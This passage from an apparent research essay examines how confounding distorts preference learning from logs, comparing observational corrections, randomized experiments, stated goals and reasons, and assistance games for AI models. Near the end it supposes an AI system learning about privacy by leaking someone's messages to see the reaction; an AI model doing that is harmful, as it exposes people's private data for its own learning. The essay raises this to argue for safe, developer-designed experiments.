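Eckles and Bakshy then discarded the hidden posts and tried to estimate the same effect from 677 million ordinary observations, in which users had no friend's post to see. These users shared the links only 0.005% of the time, since most had little interest in them. Comparing them directly with users who saw a friend's post makes it look as if seeing the post made sharing 28.5 times as likely. To correct this, they estimated each user's chance of seeing a friend share a given link, and compared users with similar chances. They repeated this with different sets of records.

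| Records used for the correction | Estimated effect | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 times | 231% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 times | 195% |
| Past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 13.1 times | 92% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 times | 31% |
| All of these | 7.4 times | 10% |

Adjusting for all the measured variables removed 97% of the bias, and the remaining gap from the experiment was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from adjusting for how often someone had already shared links from the same website, which strongly predicts whether they would share another. Age and gender are weak predictors.

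The correction failed for the fifth of websites that had been least popular beforehand. Hardly anyone had shared links to them before, so all the estimates stayed about as biased as the uncorrected one. Eckles and Bakshy warn that studies of new behavior, such as the early spread of a product, will often have the same problem. They also caution that links on one platform resemble each other, so the 97% figure may not carry over to slower behavior such as changes in diet.

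The size of the original error depends on how the effect is measured. With the same data, the uncorrected estimate was more than four times too high as a ratio but only 13% too high as a difference (126 extra shares per 100,000 views of a friend's post, when the true number was 111). A developer could therefore have used it to predict the number of extra shares, but not to find how many of the shares would have happened anyway, because the uncorrected estimate of that number was less than a quarter of the true one.

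Preference data for language models still lack a benchmark like this one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran the closest experiments, but they set the amount of confounding themselves, so the results don't show how much occurs in ordinary chat logs.

### What made the errors large or small

Adjusting for past behavior worked so well on Facebook because the confounder was a lasting interest that already showed in the records. Expertise might show in a user's earlier chats in the same way, so a developer with long histories could hope to remove much of the bias in the example of experts and novices. For a new user or a new kind of request, the developer would have little relevant history to adjust for, as with the unpopular websites.

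Long histories of behavior would do much less to correct the error that Allcott and colleagues measured. Someone who spends more time on an app than they want to this month probably did so last month too, so adjusting for past use would not reveal the excess. Long histories would not help with the students on TikTok either, because they don't include a month when everyone left. The learner's estimate of what people want would still be off by nearly half in the first case and have the wrong sign in the second.

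The wage studies fall in between. Ability and working conditions show up partly in the data, and following the same workers narrowed the estimates a good deal. But many things affect pay far more than a small risk of death does. In Lee and Taylor's data, the premium for an extra death per 10,000 workers was about 2% of wages, so even a slight association between risk and one of these larger influences could create an error bigger than the premium itself. When the effect is that small, a reasonable-looking change in the controls can move the estimate from $107 million to $1.5 million, and the only reason to disbelieve both figures came from the random inspections.

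## What experiments and questions add to records

The random inspections exposed the errors in the wage regressions because the plants that had to become safer were chosen at random. A developer who controls what people see can randomize it too, and one who can talk to people can also ask what they wanted and believed.

### Random assignment

With the experts and novices, letting a coin flip decide the length of each answer removes the log's misleading 24-point gap and leaves only sampling error. For approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from *n*₁ and *n*₂ ratings, the 95% margin around the difference is about

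$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 1,000 ratings for each length and a true approval rate of 55% for both, that is 4.4 percentage points.

| Data | Average estimate of the effect of length | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Log, 2,000 sessions | +24 points | ±4.1 |
| Log, 1,000,000 sessions | +24 points | ±0.2 |
| Random assignment, 2,000 sessions | 0 | ±4.4 |
| The same experiment, experts only | +20 points | ±5.5 |
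| The same experiment, novices only | −20 points | ±5.9 |

If an assistant has a million sessions, randomizing only 0.2% of them would be enough to show that the log is misleading. Detecting a margin of one point takes more data, about 19,000 ratings for each length. The experiment also can't show that experts and novices want opposite things unless someone records which users are experts.

An experiment's findings depend on what the developer randomizes. Randomizing responses to users' own prompts lets the developer see how people who write such prompts react to different answers, but not how a novice would judge an answer to an expert's question, because novices still don't ask those questions. For that, people have to judge prompts they didn't write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. In their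 experiment, breaking the link between goal and prompt type raised accuracy on mismatched examples more than twice as much as the best design change did. Randomizing rankings lets the developer estimate the chance that people notice each position, which propensity weighting requires.

### Choosing what to vary

Random assignment can't reveal a preference for an option that nobody is shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 15,000 people in five countries choose between responses written to express different values. They also checked which values 21 language models expressed when answering the same prompts. People's preferences varied widely, but the models' responses nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four separate responses to a prompt, only 15% of these sets included any response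 that expressed traditional values, and 30% included any that stressed economic or physical security.

Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on comparisons between responses. Models trained on ordinary responses expressed the target values barely more often than the original models did, while those trained on deliberately varied responses beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the gain shows what such data could teach a learner but doesn't measure how many people hold each value.

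Variety alone doesn't show which feature of a response people liked. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest showing people pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, and choosing the pairs where the learner's uncertainty is highest. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) did something similar without asking people in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They had a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and labelled the better version as preferred. They also attached pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labelled each pair a tie, to teach the reward model to ignore irrelevant differences. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%.

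The labels on these rewritten pairs record the direction of the rewrite, not anyone's reaction to it. Training on the pairs can make a reward model give less weight to length, but no number of them would show whether people would trade some accuracy for a kinder tone.

### Asking about goals and beliefs

People who judge responses to prompts they didn't write have to guess what the writer needed. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied vague questions such as whether coffee is good for you, where the best answer depends on facts such as the reader's blood pressure. They added invented follow-up questions and answers to each question as context, then asked people and language models to compare responses. Agreement between judges rose by roughly 3 to 10 points, though for the human judges only the largest gain was statistically reliable.

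Context also changed which model won. Without it, language model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. With it, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% on the same answers. Human judges given the context still preferred Gemini's answers, and switched to GPT-4o only when the two models had also seen the context before answering. Because the context was invented, the study shows that an unstated goal affects the verdict, but it does not show that users would state their own goals accurately.

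People can also report their beliefs, and asking for them addresses Manski's point that one choice fits many combinations of beliefs and preferences. If Ana and Ben, who turned down the same degree, each say how likely they thought it was to lead to the career, the learner can work out how much each values that career. The answers have to be fairly accurate, though. If Ben says 30% but acts on 20%, the learner will estimate the value he places on the career at 3.2 instead of 4.8.

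### Asking for reasons

Reasons can show which of several features mattered, as they did in the simulation with the large red cube. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used language in a similar way with a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration that happens to avoid the laptop and pass near the person fits several preferences, and the instruction "Stay away from the laptop" shows which one was meant. A language model used the instruction to identify the relevant measurements, and training discouraged the reward from depending on the rest.

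This method did up to 15% better than earlier ones and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The earlier methods also received the instructions, so the gain comes from using them better. Vague instructions remained a problem. When someone said only "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right answer 76% of the time.

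In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared messages that AI agents had written on someone's behalf, marked leaks of sensitive information and omissions of useful information, and explained their choices. When language model judges could read these annotations, their agreement about leaks in new messages rose from 0.47 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tamber and colleagues also used such a judge to train small models. For one model with 4 billion parameters, the share of messages with neither a leak nor an omission rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. Training it with a reward model that had learned from the labels and preferences, but not the reasons, raised the share to 26.1%. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of reasons, because the two methods also differ in other ways. In particular, the judge could read people's comments on the same scenario it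 was scoring.

A more direct test is whether people's stated criteria predict their choices. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, about 1,000 people ranked responses to contested prompts, rated possible criteria from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The researchers turned the ratings into scores and tested them on new responses. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's overall order for about three quarters of pairs. Some of the errors must come from disagreement between people, since each prompt had one set of scores for everyone. On a question about polygyny in Senegal, for example, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context.

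### When the answers are wrong

People forget why they chose something, give the reason that sounds best, or make one up because someone asked. A list of criteria can also suggest reasons they didn't have when they chose. Tamber and colleagues required explanations of a minimum length, used a language model to flag poor ones, and removed annotators whose work failed a manual review. Annotators also had to record a judgment before seeing an AI-written comparison of the two messages, and could then use the comparison to revise their judgment. Checks like these can catch careless explanations, but a specific and plausible explanation may still be false.

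The damage from false answers depends on how the learner uses them. Suppose the assistant asks users whether they are experts, and a fifth of the novices say yes because they don't want a simplified answer. If the developer uses these replies to correct the original log, the apparent effect of length falls from 24 points to 7, whereas honest replies would have brought it to zero. In a randomized experiment, the average effect stays at zero whatever people say about themselves. The false replies only make the two groups look more alike, and the apparent preference of self-described experts for long answers shrinks from 20 points to 13.

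### Assistance games

A system can also ask questions while it works. An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, models this situation as one where a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. Early versions had around ten or fewer unknown reward parameters, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

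The assistant has a reason to ask because it earns reward only by giving the person what they want. Consider the person walking to the closed café, and an assistant that can redirect them to another café. Say this is worth 1 if they want coffee and −1 if they want a walk, while asking first costs 0.1. If *p* is the probability that they want coffee, then

$$\text{redirect: } 2p-1, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0, \qquad \text{ask: } p-0.1$$

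Allowing for the person's ignorance of the opening hours gave *p* = 59%. Redirecting is then worth 0.18 and asking 0.49, so the assistant asks, which it would have no reason to do if it were certain of the answer.

But the learner that wrongly assumed the person knew the opening hours arrived at *p* = 9%. For that assistant, asking is worth −0.01, so it doesn't ask, and the person goes without coffee. Its uncertainty about what the person wants doesn't protect it, because the error is in its model of how people act, and that error makes the question seem not worth asking. Confounding has the same effect. An assistant that learned from the log without allowing for hidden expertise would become more and more certain that users like long answers, and would stop checking.

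*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related criticism that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which reward function a person has but assumes the person has one. If someone's values can't all be ranked on a single scale, the assistant is trying to learn a reward function that doesn't exist. A designer can add possibilities such as mistaken beliefs, hidden expertise or conflicting values, but the assistant can learn only about the possibilities the designer included.

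*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that people who know an assistant is learning from them may also choose an action partly to influence it. For example, a user might give a good answer a thumbs-down because they want shorter ones in future. An assistant that expects to be taught can interpret this correctly, but one that treats the rating as an ordinary reaction will conclude that the answer was bad.

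### The costs of intervening

Experiments on people need consent, and the people who consent may be unusual. If 80% of the volunteers for the experiment on answer length were experts, long answers would come out 12 points ahead. That result would hold for the volunteers but not for users as a whole. It would also be hard to test whether people want flattery after telling them that some of the compliments are random.

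Researchers can't randomize many important choices, such as careers, marriages and dangerous jobs. They can ask people about these choices, but then the conclusion depends on people's answers. They can also vary something small that affects a choice, but then the conclusion depends on the few people whose decisions it changes.

When neither experiments nor questions will work, a developer can assume a limit on how strong the hidden factor is and calculate a range for the true effect. Suppose the developer assumes that users who got long answers and users who got short ones would differ by at most 10 points in how often they approve the same kind of answer. The log's 24-point gap would then put the true effect between 14 and 34 points. In fact the two groups differ by 40 points in how often they approve long answers, and the true effect is zero, so the range misses it. A limit of 40 points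 gives a range from −16 to 57, which includes the true effect but doesn't show whether long answers are better or worse. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) also uses ranges, choosing actions by their worst case. It combines data from several settings, with proxies and similar aids, to correct for hidden confounders. Its ranges reflect limited data rather than an assumed limit on the confounder.

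Letting the AI system run the experiments itself creates another problem. *Problems with learning values from observation* points out that developers favor observation partly because they don't want an unaligned system to act in the world. If observation isn't enough, they have to ensure the system can intervene safely before it has learned the values that would make it safe. For example, a system unsure how much people care about privacy could learn a lot by leaking someone's messages and watching what happened. To rule that out, it would already need to give privacy some weight.

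Developers can avoid much of this by designing the experiments themselves and varying only things they already consider harmless, such as the length of an answer. This helps less when it is hard to tell in advance whether an option is harmless, which is often when developers most need to know what people want.

### Variation that deployment already provides

Deployed systems already vary what they show people. A chatbot gives different answers to different people, and a feed changes its order every day. But most of this variation depends on the user, as the length of answers did with the experts and novices, so the logs mostly can't replace experiments.

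Some of the variation in a language model's answers is random, because models usually choose their words partly by chance. Two people who send the same prompt with the same history can therefore get answers of different lengths for reasons unrelated to either of them. This random variation works as an experiment if the log records everything that influenced the model, including its stored memories of the user. Exact repeats of an input are rare, so in practice the developer also has to estimate how likely each kind of answer was for each input.

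Suppose only experts ask technical questions, the log records which questions were technical, and chance decides the answer's length within each type of question. The developer can then compare long and short answers within each type and average the results, which gives the correct effect of zero. But experts get short answers only a tenth of the time, so 2,000 sessions give a margin of error of 6.9 points instead of the experiment's 4.4, and matching the experiment takes about 5,000 sessions. If experts always got long answers, the log would contain no short answers to experts for comparison, however many sessions it covered.

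Chance variation may also miss the options that matter. Zhang and colleagues found very uniform responses even though the models sampled with plenty of randomness, and more randomness didn't reliably add more variety of values. When a model happens to write a longer answer, it usually changes the content too, so nobody can tell from the log which of the two the user liked. A/B tests of product versions have the same weakness, because a new version usually changes many things at once.

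Developers could make variation in the system's responses more useful by recording the probability of each response and reserving a small share of sessions for responses the system would rarely produce. Some users would then get answers they are predicted to like less, and they might not know why.
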